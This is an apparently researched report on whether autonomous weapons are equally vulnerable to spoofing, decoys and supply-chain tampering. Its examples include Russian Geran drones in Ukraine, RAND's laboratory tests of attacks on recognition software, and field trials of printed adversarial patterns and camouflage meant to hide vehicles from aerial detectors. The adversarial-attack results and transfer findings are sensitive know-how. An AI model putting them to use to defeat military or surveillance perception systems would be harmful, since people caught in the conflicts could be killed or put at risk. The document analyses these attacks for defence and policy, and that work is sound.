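# Is the vulnerability of autonomous weapons to spoofing and compromise really symmetric between adversaries?

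## How autonomous weapons can be misled, and what symmetry would mean

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. This definition follows US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which has governed American policy on these weapons since 2012. The 2023 revision also covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can strike without further input, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed nearly the same definition. Governments still have not agreed on a common one, and UN talks on rules for these weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to hold more talks, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

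Any machine that acts on what it senses can act on false information. An opponent can send a weapon false signals, show it objects that its software misreads, or tamper with its parts and programs before the weapon is delivered. Whether rival militaries are equally vulnerable depends on the weapon, the type of weakness, and what "equally" means. The common assumption that they are rests on their use of similar sensors, satellites and software.

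### Autonomy comes by function

Militaries rarely automate a whole weapon at once. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists the tasks a machine can take over in an engagement: finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to an operator, ranking them, timing the shot, and homing in on the target at the end. CNAS (2021) calls this sequence "detect-to-engage". A long-range weapon also has to navigate. Designers can automate any of these tasks and leave the rest to a person.

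Weapons that do all of this are older than the current debate. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* points out that land and sea mines are very simple examples. Another example, from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. It arguably meets the Pentagon's definition too. The same article describes the Altius, a drone made by the American firm Anduril. The Altius can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone, yet in 2023 the company's chief executive described an operator making the final call on each strike. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Altius could therefore change category if its orders changed, even if its hardware stayed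 the same.

### One drone, from factory to target

The Geran-2 is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136, a propeller-driven drone that flies hundreds of miles and explodes on impact. Faster jet-powered versions have appeared since, but the propeller type still made up most of the Gerans and Shaheds that Russia launched in August 2026, Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*. In June 2025, Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran-2 from a new series over Sumy Oblast, in north-eastern Ukraine, and the country's military intelligence took it apart. It contained an infrared camera, an American Nvidia minicomputer, an Iranian satellite-navigation unit with protection against jamming, and a radio modem, according to Khrystoforov (2025) in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*. The drone depended on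 different components at different points of its flight.

The dependence begins in the factory. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *From Shahed to Geran* describes Russian Geran drones with Chinese copies of a German engine, Chinese navigation antennas and Chinese modems. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals details of Russian drone carrying Verba anti-aircraft missiles* (2026) reports that in another Geran, Ukrainian intelligence found a Japanese motion sensor introduced for driver assistance in civilian cars. One drone that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025 had been given its satellite receiver only a week earlier. A factory working at that pace has to take much of what is inside each chip on trust.

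The basic Geran follows a route that its crew loads before launch. It finds its position from the signals of navigation satellites, such as those of the American GPS or Russia's GLONASS. If those signals fail, it falls back on an inertial unit, which estimates position from the drone's accelerations and turns. The estimate drifts, so the unit limits how far the drone strays but cannot hold it exactly on course. Some Ukrainian long-range drones instead fall back on cameras that scan roads, rivers and the shape of the land, and software matches the view against stored satellite pictures, according to the ministry account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). Such a drone no longer needs the satellite signal, but it needs a working camera, an accurate stored map and software that correctly matches the camera's view to the map.

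Many Gerans now also carry radios that relay signals from one drone to the next, so an operator in Russia can watch live video and redirect the weapon in flight. CSIS dates the change to the summer of 2025. The drones had previously flown without an operator, and the change gave Ukraine a radio link to jam.

In the last stretch, the camera and the computer take over. According to Ukrainian intelligence, the computer in the Sumy drone could pick out a target automatically by comparing the camera's images with preloaded target models. With the jet-powered Geran-4 Seeker, which struck grain ships in the port of Chornomorsk in July 2026, the operator instead picks out the ship and locks the drone onto it. A hobbyist computer running machine-vision software then flies the final approach, even if jamming cuts the radio link, as Euromaidan Press' *A $50 computer just flew Russia’s newest jet drone*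 explains. Other weapons use radar at this stage or, like the Harpy, home in on the other side's radar.

### Sensors, navigation and the supply chain

An opponent can shoot down an autonomous drone, deceive its sensors or navigation, or tamper with it before use. "Deceive" here means giving the drone an input that makes it behave in a way its operators did not intend.

The oldest trick against sensors is the decoy, an object built to pass for a real target or threat. Examples include inflatable tanks and cheap drones that look like armed ones on radar. A good decoy fools people as well as machines. An adversarial pattern is more specialised. It is computed to make an image-recognition model miss an object or mislabel it. A person looking at the same object may notice nothing, or only some odd paint.

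The standard example is a road sign. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper by Vignard for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes a self-driving car whose software reads an altered stop sign as a speed limit and acts on the mistake. Kallenborn notes that stickers alone have caused such errors, and hopes that a military system would carry several kinds of sensor to prevent anything so simple. The example shows that the weakness exists, but it is poor evidence about how a moving drone would identify a distant vehicle under netting and through smoke.

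The two main methods of attacking navigation are jamming and spoofing. Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. A drone's software can detect that jamming has left it without a position and switch to a fallback, but it cannot tell that a spoofed position is wrong unless another onboard instrument contradicts the receiver. Jamming therefore tends to make a weapon miss, whereas spoofing can send it somewhere else, and the attacker does not always control where. Ukrainian drones that Russian interference pushed off course have ended up in NATO airspace.

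Supply-chain compromise is tampering with parts, software, data or models before they reach the user. The Pentagon's 2012 directive already listed enemy cyber attacks and infiltration into industry among the possible causes of failure, according to *Weapons Autonomy*, a notice the Federation of American Scientists published at the time. Vignard adds that militaries now take much of their technology from civilian firms, which did not build it to military security standards, and that a backdoor or accidental coding error in shared software is present in every weapon of the class. She also cites Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's head of weapons testing, who concluded after a review in 2014 that nearly all the US systems his office had tested were significantly vulnerable to cyber attack. Friendly testers found these vulnerabilities, and the finding does not establish that any enemy had used them.

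Tampering also differs from the other methods in how many drones it can affect. A spoofing transmitter affects only the drones within its range, while a hidden flaw could affect a whole fleet at once, when the tamperer chooses. But a routine software update could happen to remove the flaw before it is used.

### How much the battlefield evidence can bear

Most public evidence of deception in war comes from Ukraine, and most of the weapons there are autonomous in only some functions. Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard called this "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. The Kyiv Independent has reported that pilots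 who fly small drones by video still click on the target before the software takes over.

The most likely exception is the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence describes as able to search for targets and strike them by itself. Analysts have not settled how to classify it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a single drone and that the V2U comes closest, but a few pages later it says that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". On the Ukrainian side, the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy has claimed that drones in one test had full authority to select and kill targets with no human oversight. Kyiv has not confirmed this, and its official position is that it fields no such weapons, according to the Small Wars Journal (2026). Neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian account includes any public record of how these weapons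 perform against deception.

The evidence on navigation applies well to more autonomous weapons, because a receiver that accepts a false signal gives a false position whether a person or a program chooses the target. The same is true of a flawed chip. The evidence on target recognition is a poor guide, because an operator has already looked at the ship that a Seeker attacks, and a decoy would have to fool that operator first. Without an operator, that check is gone, so the record from Ukraine may understate what decoys and adversarial patterns could do to a weapon that chooses its own targets. The record may also overstate the danger from jamming, because a weapon that navigates by camera and needs no radio link has few signals to disrupt.

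Nearly all the figures come from one of the warring sides. The detailed inspections are of wreckage, so investigators know most about the drones that came down where the other side could collect them.

### Users and deceivers

Computer scientists use "attacker" for whoever attacks the system, while soldiers use it for whoever attacks territory, and these are often opposite sides. When Russia sends Geran drones towards Ukrainian cities at night, it is the attacker in the military sense. Ukrainian crews on the ground defend the cities by jamming and spoofing the drones' navigation, which makes Ukraine the attacker in the computer scientist's sense. In early 2026 a Ukrainian Air Force official claimed that this electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks, a figure that CSIS repeats. The claim does not separate jamming from spoofing.

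To avoid confusion, this section calls the side that operates the weapon the user, and the side that tries to mislead or tamper with it the deceiver. These roles depend on whose weapon is being used. When Ukrainian drones head for targets in Russia, Ukraine is the user and Russia the deceiver, although Russia began the invasion. The deceiver can also be the attacker. An air force that sends decoys ahead of its bombers is deceiving the air-defence system of the country it attacks, so the defending country is the user.

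### Four questions in one word

Calling a vulnerability symmetric can mean any or all of four things: that both sides are equally exposed to it, equally able to exploit it in each other's weapons, equally quick to fix it, and equally harmed when someone exploits it. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Exposure depends on how much a side has handed over to machines, and to which ones. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Russia launched roughly 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025 alone, against 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. A military that relies this heavily on one type of weapon has more to lose if that weapon's navigation fails than an opponent that owns the same receiver but seldom uses it. Exposure also depends on the available alternatives. Ukraine can steer drones through Starlink satellite terminals and Russia cannot, which Euromaidan Press considers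 one reason Russian drones need software that can finish an attack alone. The same jamming therefore pushes the two sides to depend on different systems, each with its own weak points.

Exploiting a weakness takes access and knowledge. Kallenborn suggests that unreliable autonomous weapons may favour the defence, because a defending army has more control over the environment where the weapon must work. It can choose where to put its transmitters and what an approaching camera will see. When a one-way drone comes down in recoverable condition, as the Sumy drone did, the other side also gets a sample to study. An army with no electronic-warfare units and no laboratory gains little from either advantage, however vulnerable its enemy may be.

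CSIS contrasts repair in Russia, where changes to the Geran follow battlefield experience within weeks, with repair in the United States, where altering a weapon already in service requires a formal engineering proposal. The paper argues for reform of American procurement and relies on a single Russian programme, so a wider survey might find a smaller contrast. Still, two armies that discover the same flaw on the same day could take very different lengths of time to fix it. There may also be some flaws that no one could fix quickly. Vignard asks whether operators could patch, recall or even switch off a weapon that is out of contact on a long deployment.

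Harm is the hardest of the four to assign, because it need not fall on the side whose weapon failed. If spoofing steers a Geran into an empty field, Russia loses one drone. If the drone hits a block of flats instead, the dead are Ukrainian, because it was over Ukraine when it was diverted. A drone that crosses a border can harm a country that is not in the war. The user can also lose more than the weapon itself. Vignard warns that if an opponent turned an autonomous weapon against its own side, the army might have to ground the entire class while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, a human error or an attack. Grounding would weaken an army that had built its forces around that class far more than one with other weapons available.

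## RAND's laboratory tests: what a deceiver must know and how fast the user can repair

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) used laboratory tests to measure how much a deceiver gains from knowing an enemy's software and how well the user can repair the damage. They did the research for RAND, an American research organisation, on behalf of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and published it as *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They finished the research in August 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and later work has confirmed some of their findings and overturned others.

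The researchers imagined a near-future search in which one side, the user, looks for a valuable enemy object with cameras, radar that images the ground, and equipment that intercepts communications. The user collects far more data than its analysts can examine, so software sifts the data and people check only what it flags. The other side, the deceiver, wants its object to stay unflagged. No weapon fires in this scenario, but a weapon that chooses its own targets depends on the same kind of recognition.

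The deceiver could hide the object so that the software missed it (a false negative), or set out decoys so that the software reported things that were not there (false positives). Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding, partly for lack of time and money and partly because their sponsor preferred it. They also left out break-ins to the user's computer network, reasoning that an intruder with that access could do more destructive things than alter pictures.

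### Five levels of knowledge

Computer scientists, like the American standards body NIST (2025), classify attacks on recognition software by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model. In a black-box attack it has none, so it has to practise on a stand-in model of its own and hope that whatever fools the stand-in also fools the target. An attack that fools both is said to "transfer".

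A real enemy usually has partial knowledge of its target, so Zhang and colleagues tested five levels of knowledge. The target was a simple model that sorted tiny pictures into ten classes, such as cars, ships and dogs.

| What the deceiver knew | Accuracy of the user's model |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Everything (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and model design | 10% |
| Model design only | 15% |
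| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

The ten classes were equally common, so random guessing would have been right 10% of the time. The model's accuracy was just below that when the deceiver had full knowledge and just above it when the deceiver had none.

Each piece of knowledge helped the deceiver, but while a fully informed deceiver cut the model's accuracy by 65 percentage points, an uninformed one still cut it by 55. Secrecy therefore preserved only ten points of accuracy, and the model was still too inaccurate for anyone to rely on. If real weapons behaved like this, the vulnerability would be nearly symmetric in one respect, because any technically competent opponent could exploit it without a spy or a stolen copy. Capturing a weapon, as Iran did with an American underwater drone (Stone and Jeans, 2026, *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater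 drone*), would help less than one might expect.

Zhang and colleagues still advise the Pentagon to protect its model parameters and training data, because an enemy missing any of these must spend more on collecting and labelling its own pictures. In a note, though, they concede that leaks gave the deceiver only a minor advantage in their test, and say the user should weigh that advantage against the cost of secrecy.

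### What tiny pictures cannot show

The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 images, each 32 pixels square. The deceiver in the test could change any pixel directly, which an enemy on the ground cannot do to the images from a passing drone's camera. The researchers also suspected that the pictures were so alike that almost any stand-in would resemble the target. To check, they blurred the deceiver's training pictures to imitate an enemy with different cameras, but the target's accuracy rose only from 18% to 20%. If two armies had photographed different vehicles in different countries, their training pictures would differ by much more than blur.

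More recent tests on larger photographs show that black-box results can vary widely. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared published methods under the same conditions. Most methods in one family fooled the model they were developed on nearly every time. Against seven ordinary models the attacker had not used, success ranged from about 8% to about 88%, depending on the method and the target. A black-box attack may therefore work almost as well as a white-box one, or hardly at all, and a deceiver who cannot test it on the real target will not know which. That makes knowledge of the target more valuable than RAND's ten points suggest, at least to a commander deciding whether to stake something important on the deception.

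Those percentages count any mistake as a success. Forcing one particular wrong answer was much harder. One of the stronger methods that Wang and colleagues tested had an average success rate of 47% across eight ordinary models and five defences, and less than 4% against four of the defences. To hide a tank, a deceiver may only need the software to classify it as a shed or anything else harmless. Making a weapon mistake a friendly lorry for an enemy tank requires one specific error, so secrecy and defences probably give more protection against that.

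Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than in the other. *BadWorld* (2026) describes a test on two models that generate video of simulated surroundings. Disturbed images developed on the first model lowered the second's image-quality score from 0.553 to 0.515. In the opposite direction, the score fell only from 0.659 to 0.645, and a measure of background steadiness barely changed. The paper attributes the difference to the models' different image resolutions. The effects were small both ways, but two sides each using one of these models would not have been equally able to attack each other, an asymmetry that RAND's blurring test did not reveal.

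Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the American military than academic research implies, and they did not treat their 18% as a battlefield forecast. Patterns that worked on a screen were much less effective when a drone filmed them outdoors, and cruder tricks often worked better. In a test of software that identifies speakers in intercepted speech, the sophisticated attack lowered accuracy from 82% to 70%, while one simple distortion of the recording, which required no knowledge of the software, lowered it to 32%. When crude methods work this well, a side without a machine-learning laboratory can also deceive its enemy.

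There is still little public evidence about weapons in the field. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, states in *SABER* that these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Its *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that most demonstrations come from laboratories where researchers have full access to the model, and announces a 24-month programme to test autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the testers will receive different amounts of information about their targets. This amounts to repeating RAND's experiment on real systems. The work was still under way in February 2026, when Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*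 (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems.

### Defences and their price

A user can split its training data into several parts, train a separate model on each, and put one into service. If it suspects that an enemy has stolen that model, it can switch to another. The stolen copy then no longer matches the model in use, so the enemy has to fall back on a black-box attack.

But each spare learns from less data. When Zhang and colleagues split the data three ways, the resulting models were right only 10–12% of the time under a black-box attack, against 18% for a single model trained on everything. A precaution against a deceiver who knows the model had made the user more vulnerable to one who doesn't. Accuracy was also barely above the full model's 8% under a white-box attack. The researchers recommend spares only where theft is likely. Splitting the data is feasible for a military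 with an enormous archive of pictures, but not for one with a few thousand.

The researchers' other defence was to scramble the images before the model saw them, in a way the deceiver would find hard to copy. This made the attacks much less effective, however much the deceiver knew. It also cut the model's accuracy by 20%, because image recognition relies on local patterns that scrambling breaks up. That loss affects every picture the user processes, most of which no one has tampered with.

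The leading defence today is adversarial training, in which developers add deceptive images with the correct labels to the training data. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, hardened 36 model designs this way and tested some of them against one another. When the deceiver worked from an ordinary stand-in model, hardened targets kept 48% accuracy and ordinary targets 33%. When the stand-in was also hardened, ordinary targets kept 27% and hardened targets only 13%.

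Hardening therefore protected a model best against an opponent that had not hardened its own. Once both sides had hardened their models, each could use its own as a better stand-in for the other's when designing attacks. The experiment may exaggerate the danger for rival armies, because Awad and colleagues hardened all the models with the same training procedure, and armies would choose their own. But researchers publish most of these procedures in papers that engineers on both sides read.

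### The race to repair

In RAND's radar test, retraining a model restored nearly all the performance it had lost to interference. Zhang and colleagues trained the model to find and identify military vehicles in radar scenes that combined public vehicle images with wider backgrounds. It scored 57% on a measure of how well it both located and identified the vehicles. Simulated interference on the vehicles cut the score to 32%, and retraining the model to deal with that interference brought it back to 56%.

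The recovery was nearly complete, but the researchers tested the retrained model on the same kind of interference it had just learned to handle. They did not test heavier interference, which they expected could obscure a whole scene. More training would not help in that case, because a model cannot learn to recognise a vehicle when the image contains no trace of it.

Zhang and colleagues compare this with electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the Allied and Axis powers kept finding ways to defeat each other's radio and radar devices, so no device stayed effective for long. The advantage went to the side that was quicker to notice when a device had been defeated and to replace it. Zhang and colleagues expect military AI to follow the same pattern, with frequent failures on both sides.

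They also estimate how long each step takes. Engineers need days to weeks to develop a software patch or new tactics. Sending out the patch takes hours, and training people takes weeks. They give no figure for noticing the attack, because that depends on luck, how often people spot-check the results, and whether statistical alarms go off.

Hiding is especially hard to notice because a successful attack produces no alert for an analyst to examine. A decoy does produce one, and once someone recognises the decoy as fake, the user has a new example to train on. So the repair cycle that works well against decoys may never start against a hidden object.

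Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps*. They built a system that detects an attack and retrains the model automatically. On images of handwritten digits, attacks of different strengths cut accuracy to between 33% and 64%. Retraining raised accuracy on attacked images to between 82% and 95%, and accuracy on unaltered images was about 99%. Retraining worked less well when the attack was stronger than those used in the retraining examples.

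The system starts retraining when its accuracy falls by more than 5%, and it can measure accuracy only if it has the right answers. Laboratory images come with those answers, but an army searching for hidden vehicles doesn't know where all of them are.

An update does not necessarily repair a vulnerability. *Beyond Crash* (2026) reports on an adversarial pattern made for one self-driving model and then tried on a second model of a different design. It worked about as well as it did for an attacker with full knowledge, even after the second model had received further training on ordinary driving data. The two designs shared the same type of image-processing core, which may explain part of the result. A new software version therefore offers a user little assurance unless someone has trained and tested it against the specific deception.

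### Data, engineers and a way to send updates

The clearest public figures on repair speed concern the US Navy's underwater drones, which use recognition software to find mines. Updating that software used to take up to six months. In an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy did it in a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter* (Stone, 2026) reported that in April 2026, with American forces clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy awarded the software company Domino Data Lab a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand the work. A Domino executive told Reuters that drones trained on Russian mines could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year. That is a vendor's estimate, and the Navy had no immediate comment.

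This speed depends on an organisation that many armed forces lack. *Arize Ai — AMMO*, a catalogue entry from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, lists what the military needs: monitoring of models in service, efficient recovery of their data, rapid retraining, and versions of the new model that fit each weapon's hardware. A gap in any of these slows the repair, because engineers need the images to correct a mistake and the drone must be able to receive the corrected model.

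Mine-hunting is also an easier case than most, because the Navy knows it needs new examples when a new type of mine appears, and a drone that survives its mission can bring its recordings home. If a one-way attack drone misses, its last images are lost unless a radio link has already sent them back, while the deceiver may recover the wreckage. Two armies with equally good engineers could therefore repair at different speeds because one uses reusable drones and the other expendable ones.

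Hardware can also delay repair. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *ARMOR* that adversarial training often requires larger networks, which are hard to run on small platforms such as satellites. They shrank hardened radar-recognition models by a factor of up to 18 while keeping most of the protection, but they did so by designing the software and the chip together. An army that builds drones from purchased civilian boards may have no one who can do that, so it could know how to fix its model and still be unable to fit the fixed version into the weapon.

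### More sensors, and what they leave open

RAND was most hopeful about sensor fusion, which combines several kinds of sensor so that one can check another. Zhang and colleagues believed that adversarial attacks at the time could fool only one kind of sensor. A printed pattern that confuses a camera does not affect a radar, and hiding from both at once should be much harder.

Zhang and colleagues also warned that a badly designed combination of sensors can fail without enemy interference. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have failed too. In the last 5.6 seconds the software changed its classification of her at least six times, and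 each time it discarded the record of her movement, leaving too little data to predict that she would cross the car's path. They recommend software that keeps tracking an object even when unsure what it is. Uber later made such a change, and American accident investigators reported that the new version would have avoided the collision.

Research on self-driving cars has since weakened the case for fusion. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, disturbed one sensor at a time in five systems that combine cameras with radar. Moderately disturbing the camera caused severe errors even though the radar was working normally, while disturbing the radar did much less harm. The systems relied too heavily on the camera for the radar to compensate. RAND had imagined a separate detector for each sensor, with the results compared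 afterwards, which may hold up better than blending the sensors' data inside one model.

Attacks are also no longer limited to one sensor. *SoK* (2026), a review of 48 peer-reviewed papers, lists a 2021 study that produced physical objects that both camera and lidar failed to detect. RAND's assumption was therefore already out of date when its report appeared. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) adds that using software to combine sensor data creates its own weaknesses. These studies concern civilian vehicles, and none tests RAND's combination of cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. Hiding from all three is probably still difficult, which protects militaries that can afford all three but not cheap drones with a single camera.

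The rule for combining sensors also affects which deceptions will work. If the software flags an object whenever any one sensor reports it, a deceiver must fool every sensor to hide something but only one to pass off a decoy. Requiring all the sensors to agree makes decoys harder to pass off and hiding easier. In RAND's scenario, people review each flagged object, so a false positive mainly wastes their time, although enough of them could force the user to ignore the software. A weapon that fires without review could waste a missile on a false positive, or kill someone. Zhang and colleagues left decoys for future work, so their reassuring conclusion applies only to attempts to hide.

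## Printed patterns on vehicles filmed from the air

Outside the laboratory, a deceiver has to print or paint a pattern, and enough of it must remain visible through distance, dust and sunlight to cause errors in the software. Researchers have tested such patterns against aerial detectors, programs that find and label objects in pictures taken from above. In each test, the deceiver hides a vehicle and the detector's user searches for it. The deceiver's results range from complete failure to success about seven times in ten.

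### A Jeep in the desert

Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a property in the Californian desert while a drone filmed it with and without printed patterns. They assumed that the deceiver had full knowledge of the user's model, which is the best case for the deceiver. When they added the patterns to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero in all three models they tested.

The patterns had much less effect on film. With the drone at 100 feet, they made the software mark the Jeep as two objects, a mistake that might not protect the Jeep from a weapon. Above roughly 100 feet the effect disappeared, because the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

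*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the flights in more detail and calls the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". But the drone shot most of the 22 video sequences from 400 feet, so the finding mainly applies to heights at which the pattern was already blurred. The team also judged some of the results by eye, and none of the models it tested was state of the art. One model often misclassified the Jeep as a building. Glare, dust and trees made the Jeep harder to recognise and distorted the pattern.

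American aviation rules kept the drone to 400 feet, which Zhang and colleagues compare with a surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet. They conclude that a pattern visible from such distances would be far too large for a vehicle to carry and would suit only targets that seldom move. A more powerful lens would restore some of the detail, but the camera's user chooses the lens.

### A street and a car park

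A year earlier, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They filmed real cars from a tenth-floor balcony at 40 metres (about 130 feet) and from a drone at 60 metres (about 200 feet), both above the limit that RAND found. Their detector gave each car a confidence score between 0 and 1, and they counted 0.5 or more as a detection. Cars that normally scored above 0.9 scored between 0.29 and 0.40 with a printed pattern. The researchers selected these examples as illustrations, so they show that the effect is possible but not how often it occurs.

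Both teams had full knowledge of the detector, so this cannot explain the difference. But Du and colleagues prepared their patterns with hundreds of photographs of the same street and car park, taken from the same heights as the test. The RAND team prepared theirs with existing collections of aerial and satellite images before testing them in the desert. The teams also used different cameras, which may explain part of the difference. A deceiver protecting a fixed site could photograph it in advance, but could not know what height, angle or camera the enemy would choose.

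In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) asked whether the patterns that work best on a computer also work best outdoors. On the computer, they could score the same picture before and after adding the pattern, so they calculated the average share of the detector's confidence that was lost. If a car's score fell from 0.9 to 0.18, for instance, the loss was 80%. Outdoors, they couldn't film the same instant with and without the pattern, so they divided the average score in frames with the pattern by the average in frames without it. A successful deception therefore gives a high figure on the first measure and a low figure on the second.

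In computer tests, the most effective placement left the detector with 14.5% of its original confidence, and a different placement left it with 27.4%. On the street, the first placement left 43% in one test and 75% in another, while the second left only 20–34%. A deceiver who relied on the computer results would have chosen the placement that worked less well on the street.

Results also varied from car to car and between sun and shade. In the car park, the placement that had worked better on the street reduced the detector's confidence to between 21% and 75% of its normal level. For a car that normally scores 0.9, the average score would fall to between 0.19, where the detector would usually miss the car, and 0.67, where it would usually find it.

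Woo and Lee attacked YOLOv3, a detector released in 2018, and they too assumed full knowledge of it. Their results are therefore close to a worst case for that detector and are weak evidence about a newer one that the deceiver has never seen. They also don't clearly confirm the earlier findings, because they may come from a second analysis of the same footage. Their table of outdoor results cites Du and colleagues, and the sites and heights match.

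### No successes in 21 attempts

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) ran a large simulation and then a small physical test in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each from above, with and without the decal. In 21 pairs of photographs, the apparent height matched the heights in the simulation. The detector found the vehicle in all 42 of these photographs, including the 21 with the decal.

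Twenty-one failed attempts are too few to show that the decal doesn't work. If it worked 13.3% of the time, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be 0.867^21, or 5%. Researchers conventionally treat anything less likely than that as ruled out, so the test rules out success rates above 13.3%. In the simulation, the pattern worked in 12.1% of near-vertical views. At that rate, 21 straight failures would happen about 7% of the time. The physical test is therefore consistent with a decal that never works and with one that works as well as it did in the simulation.

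Even the 13.3% upper bound assumes that the 21 pairs were independent trials, but they came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position as one trial, which is the strictest approach, would raise the bound to about 35%. The researchers also excluded photographs taken from too close, and one success occurred among those. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that settling the question would take about 100 pairs, and they warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors.

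Their simulation is more informative. In 2,534 test views of three vehicles, the researchers compared each computed pattern with an ordinary decal of the same size. Four detectors missed 3–7% of vehicles carrying a computed pattern and 1–5% of those carrying the ordinary decal. Between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success came from having any object there at all. In Woo and Lee's computer test, random patterns also reduced the detector's confidence by 16–29%. Without such a comparison, a reported success rate can make computed patterns look far more effective than they are.

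The simulated patterns did better against segmentation models, which label each pixel of an image instead of drawing a box around each object. Against one of these models, a pattern worked in 69% of near-vertical views from 19–30 metres, 18% from 30–40 metres and 4% from above 50 metres. Success drops steeply beyond about 30 metres (100 feet), which is also where the effect vanished in RAND's flights. The cameras differed, so the exact match may be a coincidence, but in both cases the deception weakened as the camera moved away. It also weakened as the view became more slanted, and it never worked beyond 60 degrees from the vertical.

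Shrestha and colleagues then tested how much it helps to know the exact picture in advance. A pattern tailored to a single image fooled the segmentation model in all 24 images they tried, while the printable pattern, which had to work for every vehicle and viewpoint, fooled it in 42% of them. A real deceiver has to rely on the general kind of pattern, because the enemy's aircraft takes the picture only after the pattern is in place.

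### Full camouflage on a scale model

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*. They covered the whole surface of a 1:18 scale model car with computed camouflage and photographed it from various angles and distances. They counted the camouflage as successful when the detector's confidence score for the car fell below 50%. It succeeded 66% of the time against the four detectors used to design it, and 73% and 71% of the time against two groups of other detectors.

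The last two figures matter most for symmetry. In RAND's laboratory, knowing the target model had helped the deceiver, but here the camouflage did slightly better against models that were not used to design it. If this result held for full-size vehicles, an army could hide them from a detector it had never captured or copied.

The success rate was about ten percentage points lower on a physical object than in the simulation, so most of the effect remained. But the simulated camera was only 5–40 metres from the car and never directly above it, which is roughly the view from a road or a very low drone. The percentages also include whatever effect ordinary paint over the same area would have had.

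A scale-model car filmed from a proportionally shorter distance fills exactly the same part of the picture as a full-size car. But the model does not reproduce haze, the shake of an aircraft, or the way sunlight reflects from a large sheet of painted metal. A real vehicle also picks up mud and scratches, and its crew may hang netting or equipment on it.

Tests on toy cars can overstate or understate how well camouflage would work on real vehicles. In the physical test by Shrestha and colleagues, a segmentation model outlined the plain toy well enough to test in only 5 of 24 photographs. In simulation, the same model did so in 1,800 of 2,534 views. If software already detects a toy poorly, camouflage may appear to cause failures that would not occur with a real vehicle. On the other hand, the lack of dust and haze may make detection easier than it would be on a battlefield. A success rate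 from a 1:18 model is therefore not a reliable estimate for a lorry in combat.

### The vehicle that reappears every 3.3 seconds

Most of these tests score single images, but a drone usually films video. Zhang and colleagues consider a pattern that hides a moving vehicle in 99% of frames. At 30 frames a second, the pattern fails once every 3.3 seconds on average, which they argue is enough for "a clever processing algorithm" to track the vehicle.

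The failures may be unevenly spread without changing the average. Five minutes of video at 30 frames per second contain 9,000 frames, so a pattern that hides a vehicle in 99% of frames fails in 90. If those 90 are consecutive, the vehicle is detectable for three seconds and hidden for the other 297.

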